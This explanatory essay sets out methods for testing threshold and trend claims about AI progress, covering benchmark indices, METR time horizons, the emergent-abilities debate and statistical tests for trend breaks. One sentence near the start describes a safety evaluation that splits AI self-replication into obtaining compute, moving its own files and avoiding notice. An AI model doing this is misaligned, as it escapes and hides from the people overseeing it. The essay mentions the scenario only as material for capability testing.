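# How to test claimed thresholds and trend signals in AI capabilities and risk

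## What a claimed threshold or trend signal says

A threshold or trend claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that some measurement of today's systems helps predict something about later ones. The measurements mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Researchers give a benchmark to successive AI models, record the share of problems each model solves, and plot the scores against release dates. Companies, governments and commentators then look for patterns in the scores and charts to judge what comes next. Some of these patterns help predict later results, but others describe only past data and will not recur.

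In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that some people once thought a computer winning the world chess championship would be a sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loosely defined term for machines that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The chess claim was based on reaching a level of performance, but a claim can also be based on the slope of a trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Safety testers also break a dangerous capability into parts and treat success on the parts as a warning that the whole may follow. For example, an AI system that copied itself to outside computers would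 have to obtain computing power, move its own files and avoid notice, so testers set these tasks separately.

### The five parts of a claim

To claim a predictive threshold is to claim that a stated later outcome becomes more likely once an indicator crosses a certain level. Anyone checking the claim needs to know the indicator, the level, the outcome, the time window, and the probability of the outcome with and without the crossing.

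Popular claims rarely come in this form. The table below shows one way to rewrite a typical one, "when models pass this test, everything changes." The test and all the numbers are invented. A harness is the software, tools and context management used to run a model on a test.

| Part | Vague claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | "this test" | Share solved of a fixed set of 200 software-repair tasks, one attempt each, in a named harness |
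| Level | "pass" | At least 90%, by any publicly available model, before the end of 2027 |
| Outcome | "everything changes" | US job postings for junior programmers fall by at least a quarter |
| Time window | missing | 2028 and 2029 |
| Probability with and without the crossing | missing | 40% if a model reaches the level in time, 15% if none does |

The original claim included only part of the indicator and none of the other elements. The two probabilities are the easiest element to leave out and the most important, because they determine how much a crossing changes the forecast. If postings had a 40% chance of collapsing whether or not the score crossed the threshold, a crossing would provide no information about them, however impressive the score. If instead the figures in the table are right and the chance of a crossing is 20%, the overall probability of a collapse is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8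 × 0.15 = 0.20, and learning of a crossing doubles it to 0.40.

Both probabilities also have to refer to the same calendar period. Reaching a benchmark level before a milestone is weak evidence of a link between them, because benchmark scores mostly rise over time, and so does the number of things AI can do. Almost any level on almost any benchmark therefore comes before almost any later milestone.

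Forecasts can differ greatly when the outcome is worded slightly differently. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers who gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable within 121 years. A random subset, asked instead when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, put the 50% point at 44 years. The wording may not explain the whole gap, since people in the first group had just answered questions about particular occupations. A threshold claim with "human-level AI" as its outcome leaves room for the same variation.

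A trend signal is a change in the rate or shape of a series that is supposed to help predict the series' future or another outcome. It fits the same form as a threshold claim, with a rate in place of the level. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* comes closer to the full form than most. Its indicator is the length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The rate is a tenfold increase per year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and the outcome is AGI, with a median wait of three years. The post's summary does not give the median wait implied by the older rate, so a reader cannot tell how much the faster rate changed the forecast.

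### Thresholds for predicting and thresholds for acting

An action threshold is a level at which an organisation has decided to act or a law requires action, whether or not the level predicts anything. AI companies' safety policies contain many of these, typically capability levels at which the company has promised to add safeguards. The case for a predictive threshold depends on how often the outcome follows, while the case for an action threshold also depends on the consequences of acting needlessly and of acting too late. For example, a 1% chance of fire is reason enough to leave a building if leaving takes ten minutes and staying in a fire can kill.

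The best-known argument about warning signs in AI is Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real participants, five never reported the smoke. Yudkowsky argues that people in a group hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm gets them moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He considers an alarm poor evidence of fire, weaker than smoke under a door, and could not recall ever hearing one when there was an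 actual fire.

Yudkowsky then argues that no alarm will announce AGI, because signs of a coming technology look ambiguous at the time. Wilbur Wright predicted to his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw one. Each AI achievement can also be explained away, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned mainly that narrow methods can win at chess. Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed more about general techniques, but he saw that anyone could argue the opposite. Perhaps, he writes, statistics from a thousand Earths would show that a computer's victory at Go reliably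 precedes AGI by ten years, but nobody has those statistics.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, answered that fire alarms do not work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing as well, and the participant surrounded by actors still stayed put. She thinks people file out of schools and dormitories largely because an authority has decided beforehand that they must. She also doubts that societies need a single clear signal. Concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA grew gradually, as a few worried people investigated and persuaded others. People can also create alarms themselves. Someone can write a cautious rule long before an emergency and away from it, when doing so does not look like panic, or can make leaving easier later by saying in advance, "if the alarm goes off, I'll go outside."

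Grace and Yudkowsky disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Grace is agnostic about whether a decisive sign of AGI will come, and she grants that embarrassment slows people's response to risk. She rejects the idea that, without such a sign, people must either act now or do nothing until the end. By her own account, her historical cases come from memory and quick reading, so they show that gradual alarm is possible but not that it is fast enough. Yudkowsky cites Wright and Fermi, whose forecasts people remember because they were wrong, but his essay doesn't count the times an expert said "not soon" and was right.

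Much of Yudkowsky's conclusion is also about agreement. How widely the field accepts a level on some test as a sign of AGI is separate from how well that level predicts AGI. His point about the thousand Earths does concern prediction, and it is a serious difficulty for any threshold whose outcome can happen only once. It is much less of a problem for claims about outcomes that recur, such as the next model's score or the next doubling of a measured ability. Grace's built alarms avoid the difficulty because an organisation can adopt an action threshold without knowing the odds precisely.

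### Three measures of ability

A benchmark score is the simplest and narrowest indicator. It runs from 0% to 100%, and random guessing earns 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions. Scores near either end don't separate models, because two systems with very different capabilities may both score close to 0% on a very hard test or close to 100% on an easy one. Models now approach the maximum score on new benchmarks within months or a few years, which is too soon for a long trend line.

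Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it gives every model one number for capability and every benchmark one number for difficulty. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty, and σ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, which in the paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, through other models that took both tests.

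The formula depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the formula's slopes. The scale is therefore a choice, and Epoch AI set it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because placing the same two models at 30 and 50 would have made the difference 67%. The ratio of two trend slopes is the same on either scale, so "nearly twice as fast" can be meaningful on this index.

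A threshold or trend claimed on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) holds only as long as one accepts the index's formula. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals, so the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index to new results. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores two points above GPT-5.2, but in a later Epoch AI table it scores a quarter of a point below. Both gaps were well within the margin of error, and anyone who had announced a threshold between the two models would have had to withdraw the claim.

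METR's time horizon rates AI models on a scale of human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against how long each task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. In METR's original study, the horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, about five minutes for GPT-4 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 50-minute horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take skilled people 50 minutes, and it doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

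The tasks matter as much as the curve. They come from software engineering, related technical work and simple reasoning, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rated a large part of them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. The study projected that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that many readers took this as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. These readers kept the study's indicator and time window but replaced its projected outcome with a much larger one.

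The ECI and the time horizon are fairly closely correlated. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon, so steady growth on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

On either measure, a jump in level is different from a change in slope. Suppose an index rises 6 points a year. A one-off jump of 8 points puts it 8 points above its old path after one year and still 8 above after three. If the rate instead rises to 14 points a year, the index is 8 points above its old path after one year and 24 above after three. The two changes look alike after one year but lead to very different levels later. The rates in this example come from Epoch AI, which reports 14 points a year for the frontier since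 September 2024 and 6 for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that they brought both a jump and a faster trend on three of four measures.

### Four explanations for an apparent signal

When a trend line bends or a score crosses a level, the change may be real. Developers may have found a better training method, for example, and its effects will continue for as long as the method keeps producing gains. The change may also be a measurement artefact, produced by the test or the scale. Epoch warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which inflates their place on the index. The pattern may be a post-hoc reading, where somebody searched through many benchmarks, levels and dates and reported the most striking combination. Or it may be chance, since scores vary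 with the sample of questions and with randomness in the model's outputs, and one lucky release can skew the trend in a short series. These explanations can combine, as when a real but modest improvement looks dramatic because the analyst chose the starting date after seeing the chart.

Three tests help to separate them. Checking a claim against later data is meant to rule out patterns that exist only in the data that suggested them. Prior commitment, writing down the prediction, the measure and the analysis before the outcome is known, is meant to rule out choosing any of them to suit the result. Comparing the claim with base rates, or how often the outcome occurs in similar cases, is meant to rule out crediting a signal with events that would have happened just as often without it.

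A measurement artefact can pass all three. If a benchmark's answer key contains errors, the benchmark will mark the same correct answers wrong next year, and a preregistered forecast of low scores will come true because of those errors. Someone has to check the questions and the scoring to find them.

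## Thresholds created by the way ability is measured

Since 2022, researchers have argued over "emergent abilities", skills that language models seem to acquire all at once when they reach a certain size. If such skills arrive without warning, tests on today's models can't rule out a dangerous ability in the next one. But if they only seem sudden because of the scoring rule, scoring the same answers differently would have shown the ability growing gradually.

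### Abilities that seemed to appear at a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They gathered results from the language models of the time, many of them obtained with few-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model answers a new question without further training. They plotted each score against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. On the emergent tasks, scores stayed at the level of random guessing as compute grew, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and then rose far above that level.

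The table gives the sizes at which some of these scores left chance level. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
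| TruthfulQA, answering questions truthfully | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, telling apart the meanings of a word | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context shows why the pattern worried people. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which had the same basic design and about eight times the training compute, succeeded. The flat scores of the smaller models gave no sign that this would happen. Wei and colleagues did expect, though, that better training data would lower the sizes in the table.

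### Scores that give no partial credit

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose an answer earns a point only if all 30 of its tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of earning the point is then the accuracy on a single token raised to the 30th power.

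| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The middle column improves steadily while the last one stays near zero and then shoots up, although both describe the same models.

In the general version of the argument, a model's loss falls smoothly as its number of parameters grows. Loss means cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The probability of one right token is e^(−loss), and the probability of L right tokens in a row is e^(−L × loss). Longer answers therefore need a lower loss before the score rises noticeably above zero. This fits GPT-3's arithmetic results, in which only the larger model managed the longer sums.

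Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't independent. If a model's errors cluster in the same few answers, it gets more answers entirely right than the table implies. Test size matters too. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has an 88% chance of getting no answers right on a 100-question test, so it will probably appear completely unable to do the task.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can create apparent thresholds, using GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When whole answers were scored, the ability to produce four or five correct digits seemed to appear abruptly. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions,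 every model scored above chance even on whole answers. OpenAI offered only four sizes at the time, the largest 26 times as big as the next, and a curve through so few points can easily look abrupt.

Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem of exact-match scoring, but they thought it did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. A model earns the point when it assigns the correct option the highest probability, so a rise from 0.24 to 0.26 can turn a wrong answer into a right one. When they scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

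They also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice scoring. This figure is weaker evidence than the rescored outputs, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever their cause.

The most direct demonstration came from image models, where Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images rebuilt to within a chosen error, a sharp threshold appeared. They also trained models to classify handwritten characters. These models improved steadily when scored on single images, but abruptly when they had to label several images in a row correctly to score a point.

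These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they could not query some of the models in which jumps were reported, including PaLM and Gopher.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Sometimes the whole answer has to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is no use to the sender. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many practical and policy settings the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. For such uses, the rise from 4% to 74% is a real threshold. In the idealised example, anyone who tracked per-token accuracy and knew the length of the answers could have predicted it. Real tasks have proved harder to forecast. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss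 was improving while scores were still near chance, but the loss did not predict the model size at which scores would rise.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the threshold for emergent abilities lies in pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. They considered size a poor guide because the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on more and better-filtered text, could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

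Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested copies saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on less text. All the models used the same architecture, the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve for each of 12 datasets. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

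Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability a model gave the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 25% on every question. A model can improve to 0.75 by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without knowing any more right ones. A continuous metric may therefore improve for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question.

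This is good evidence that some thresholds remain when the metric changes, but it covers only two of the four datasets, because the maths problems were still scored by exact match. The loss value of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other developers' models, since loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

Later work has found similar thresholds on a smaller scale. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models had to recognise a sequence from earlier in their input and continue it. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but in one comparison their ability jumped at a loss of about 0.065 whatever their size. In another, the smallest model jumped at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a jump in accuracy alone proves little, but reports discontinuous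 changes in continuous measures taken inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

For forecasting, a loss threshold is useful only if someone can locate it before any model crosses it. Snell and colleagues attempted this with fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss, which means that weaker models can do the task, and more examples shift the starting point further. Snell and colleagues treated each score as flat until the loss falls to a point E and as a straight line after that. They described the shift with the formula

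E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C come from fitting the data. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, that scored at or near chance on four benchmarks, and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four predictions were off by well under 0.1 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), their standard for success. They also hid the later copies of the small model to measure how far ahead the method could predict. It could predict up to 4.3 times the training compute ahead on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice on the language tests CommonsenseQA and CoLA, and some of the predictions failed. For tasks on which models already score above chance,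 OpenAI has forecast scores from models with a thousandth of the compute.

A margin of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a hard programming benchmark, with Meta's LLaMA 2 models. They predicted a jump about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which meant going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast. Their four successes are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because they compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks and used the one that was generally the most accurate.

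### One training run per size

Most scaling plots use a single training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the seed. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

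At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. The share of successful runs and their average score both grew gradually with model size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, and a researcher who trains one model per size will probably see something close to it.

In an invented example, a training run either fails and scores 0% or succeeds and scores 80%, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 8% to 24%, 48% and 72%. But someone who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 80%. That jump comes at the third size a little less than half the time and otherwise at the second or fourth, so another researcher who repeats the work with new seeds could report a different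 threshold.

Some of the thresholds in the experiment were real. Models with only one layer never solved the longer sums, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them, and successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had enough layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who did only one run per size would usually have overestimated the threshold.

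The results don't fully support either side of the argument about emergence. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score based on the worst token in each answer, and the two clusters remained, so a smoother metric would not have turned these jumps into gradual curves. But the size at which a particular run succeeds depends partly on luck.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead made 80 versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the open Qwen2.5 family by resetting its last layers to random values. They trained each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most versions scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, some still scored near 0% and others reached 25% or more. With more than 20%, all of them scored at about chance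 level or above. Since guessing earns 25%, much of this jump came from learning to reply with one of four letters, and a reader who saw only the scores could mistake it for a sudden gain in knowledge.

Nobody has shown how much the random seed matters for the largest models. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 comes from three long training runs, one at each model size. The three runs agree, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but three is a small sample.

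### Scales without a natural unit

The ECI has no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the ratio of two trend slopes. The ratio does change if the scale is stretched unevenly, so that a point at the top covers more or less ability than a point at the bottom. The benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine which version of the scale is right.

The S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's formula is the logistic function. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, each model is one unit better than the one before, so progress is steady. On the cumulative normal curve, which is also common in test theory, the three steps are 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49 units, so progress is slowing down. Switching between these two curves would mostly change the details of the ECI. But if each benchmark can have its own rising curve of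 any shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and it is meaningless to say that progress became "twice as fast".

METR measures time horizons in minutes of skilled human work, but minutes may not be the right measure of ability. On METR's figures, the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That gain of about 7 hours is larger than all earlier progress on this measure, but it is only a little more than one doubling, compared with about thirteen doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Differences in human working time may also overstate differences in ability. METR's own engineers did tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the people it hired to do timed attempts, but few people would call the engineers ten times as capable.

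Both the ECI and the time horizon rose faster from 2024 on, but the two measures may share an artefact, so their agreement may not confirm that ability sped up. Each combines older, easier tests with newer, harder ones, and the newer tests tend to separate models more sharply. Long software tasks work much like the 30-token answer. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 35% to 60%. Ability could therefore grow at a constant rate while a chart of the combined scores bends upward where the newer tests take over.

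The benchmark slopes in Epoch's formula allow for this, but only if they are estimated correctly. If models go from 27% to 73% on a benchmark whose true slope is 2, they have gained one unit of capability, but a fit that put the slope at 1 would show a gain of two units and double the apparent pace. In Epoch's fit, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of older ones. Without the fit's penalty on large slopes, the ratio is about two. The newer benchmarks also concentrate on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best, so the index may have shifted toward those models' strengths.

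METR fits a single curve to each model's results on tasks ranging from software steps that take seconds to projects that take hours. As a result, a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks into successes lowers its estimate by about a quarter, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve is steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

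The 2024 speed-up may still be real. Reasoning models arrived in the same period as the new tests, and better training would also bend both measures. Only one of Epoch AI's four measures, the WeirdML benchmark, showed no speed-up. Because WeirdML is a single benchmark, it has no join between older and newer tests, so its result fits the artefact explanation, but one exception is weak evidence. A better check would use a fixed set of tasks with similar slopes, some easy enough to separate the models of 2023 and others hard enough to separate today's. A third index built from the same kinds of benchmark could bend in 2024 for the same reason as the other two.

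## How searching past data produces false breaks

Even with a sound measure, someone who searches a noisy series for a turning point will often find a date after which the points seem to climb faster. Luck would be a much less plausible explanation if they had named that date before the data came in. Philosophers have long disagreed about why it should matter whether the prediction or the data came first, and their dispute helps show how to test a break found by searching.

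### Prediction against accommodation

A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being designed to. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) distinguishes two claims. The strong claim is that prediction is in itself better evidence than accommodation. The weak claim is that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a hypothesis credible, such as a reliable method behind it.

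The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about flip 100, although both give the same sequence and the first 99 flips match it. Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The difference in trust then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern.

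Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, traced the advantage of prediction to overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Their argument has five steps:

1. Measurements contain noise, so even the true curve misses most of the points.
2. A curve with more adjustable parameters can pass closer to the points, partly by following the noise.
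3. The noise does not recur, so a curve that follows it predicts new points badly.
4. Someone who builds a theory with all the data in hand may have overfitted them. Someone who has not seen part of the data cannot have fitted the noise in that part.
5. For an outsider who doesn't know how a theory was built, its correct predictions are therefore evidence that it is not overfitted.

In their example, Penny builds a theory on the first part of a data set and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers on the whole set. An outsider who knows only this has some reason to prefer Penny's theory. The reason disappears if both women propose the same theory, or if the outsider can calculate how much each theory gained from its flexibility. One way to do so is the Akaike information criterion, which in the form Hitchcock and Sober use scores a family of curves as

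log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight trend line has two, an intercept and a slope. Two separate lines have four, and a break date chosen from the data adds a fifth. The broken trend therefore has to raise the first term by more than 3 to score better.

John Maynard Keynes had rejected the special status of prediction in 1921, and Colin Howson later developed the objection. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

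1. How far data support a hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis states, what the data are and what else people know.
2. None of these depends on when somebody thought of the hypothesis, or why.
3. The same data therefore give the same hypothesis the same support, whoever came first.
4. Predictions seem stronger because people rarely make them without some earlier reason to believe the hypothesis. Without such a reason, a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first.

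Howson also showed that fitting a hypothesis to the data isn't a defect in itself. Suppose someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that 30% are black, and proposes that about 30% of all tickets in the urn are black. The hypothesis comes from the data, and the data strongly support it.

Hitchcock and Sober can accept nearly all of this, since they give prediction no advantage once an outsider can compare the theories directly. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much an outsider knows. If an analyst listed every date, metric and curve they had considered, a statistician could work out, without new data, how often such a search finds a break in pure noise. But readers usually see only one finished chart. When the search is partly hidden, readers can learn something about it from a later successful prediction that they can't learn from the chart.

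Accommodation has an advantage over prediction because, as Dellsén points out, nobody can have manipulated data to support a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Benchmark scores published before anyone claimed a break therefore can't have been manipulated to support that claim. Someone who has publicly predicted a break, however, has a motive to find it in the next batch of scores.

### Forking paths

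Deborah Mayo's example of a bad search, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. If 20 comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

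An analyst who runs only one test can have the same problem. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem depends on how many comparisons the analyst could have made if the data had looked different. In one of their examples, a researcher studies differences in maths skills between supporters of different political parties. The researcher could take an effect among men only, among women only, or in the whole sample as support for the original theory. If they see an effect among men, they may test only that and never feel that they searched.

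Forking paths differ from multiple testing in what the researcher computes. In multiple testing, the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. On a forking path, the researcher runs one test, T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ(y) is the set of choices that the data prompted. This distinction answers the economics student Michael Wiebe, who objected that forking paths were simply multiple testing in an exchange that appears in Gelman (2018), *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*. The usual 5% error rate assumes that the choices were fixed before the data arrived. Suppose a chart suggests one of two starting dates, the two tests are independent, and the analyst, judging by eye, always picks the date with the stronger result. The false-finding rate is then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if the analyst had run both tests and reported the stronger result.

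Researchers can find false breaks in past data without being dishonest. In *Questions about too good to be true*, Gelman (2014) declines to judge whether the researchers in one disputed study were mining their data. They had still chosen which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to study, and the data could have influenced all of these choices.

Anyone who looks for a trend break in AI progress has at least five such choices to make:

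- where the series starts, which can include or leave out a slow early stretch;
- which models to include, for example all of them or only those at the frontier;
- which metric to plot;
- whether to plot the metric itself or its logarithm;
- whether the trend may jump at the break, or only change its slope.

If each of the five choices has two options, there are 32 possible analyses. Many of them would give the same result, so the chance of a false finding is well below what 32 independent tests would produce, but nobody can work out the exact chance from the finished chart. Writing down the choices in advance removes most of this problem.

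The choice of metric alone can reverse a conclusion. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often people share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares is right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both might publish the first as a success and leave out the second.

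### Testing for a break

Some searches are simple enough to correct for, and a search over break dates is one of them. Let y_i be the score of model i, usually on a logarithmic scale, and t_i its release date. With no break, one line describes the whole series:

y_i = a + b·t_i + e_i,

where e_i is noise. With a break at date τ, there are two:

y_i = a₁ + b₁·t_i + e_i for models released before τ,
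y_i = a₂ + b₂·t_i + e_i for models released at τ or later.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, measures whether they fit better by more than the extra freedom would explain. Call the sum of squared gaps between the points and the single line RSS₀, and the sums for the two segments RSS₁ and RSS₂. For n models,

F(τ) = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] ÷ [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 4)].

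The first bracket is the improvement for each of the two added parameters, and the second is the remaining noise. If there is no break, the date was fixed in advance, and the noise is independent and normally distributed with constant variance, F exceeds 3.0 in 5% of long series. Short series need a higher cutoff because they give a poorer estimate of the noise, and for 17 models it is 3.8.

An analyst who tries every date and reports the one with the largest F can't use these values. The 64% calculation doesn't apply either, because it requires independent tests. Moving the break past one model shifts only a single point from one segment to the other, so neighbouring dates give similar values of F. With 12 candidate dates, the false-finding rate lies between 5%, the rate if all the tests were identical, and 46%, the rate if they were all independent.

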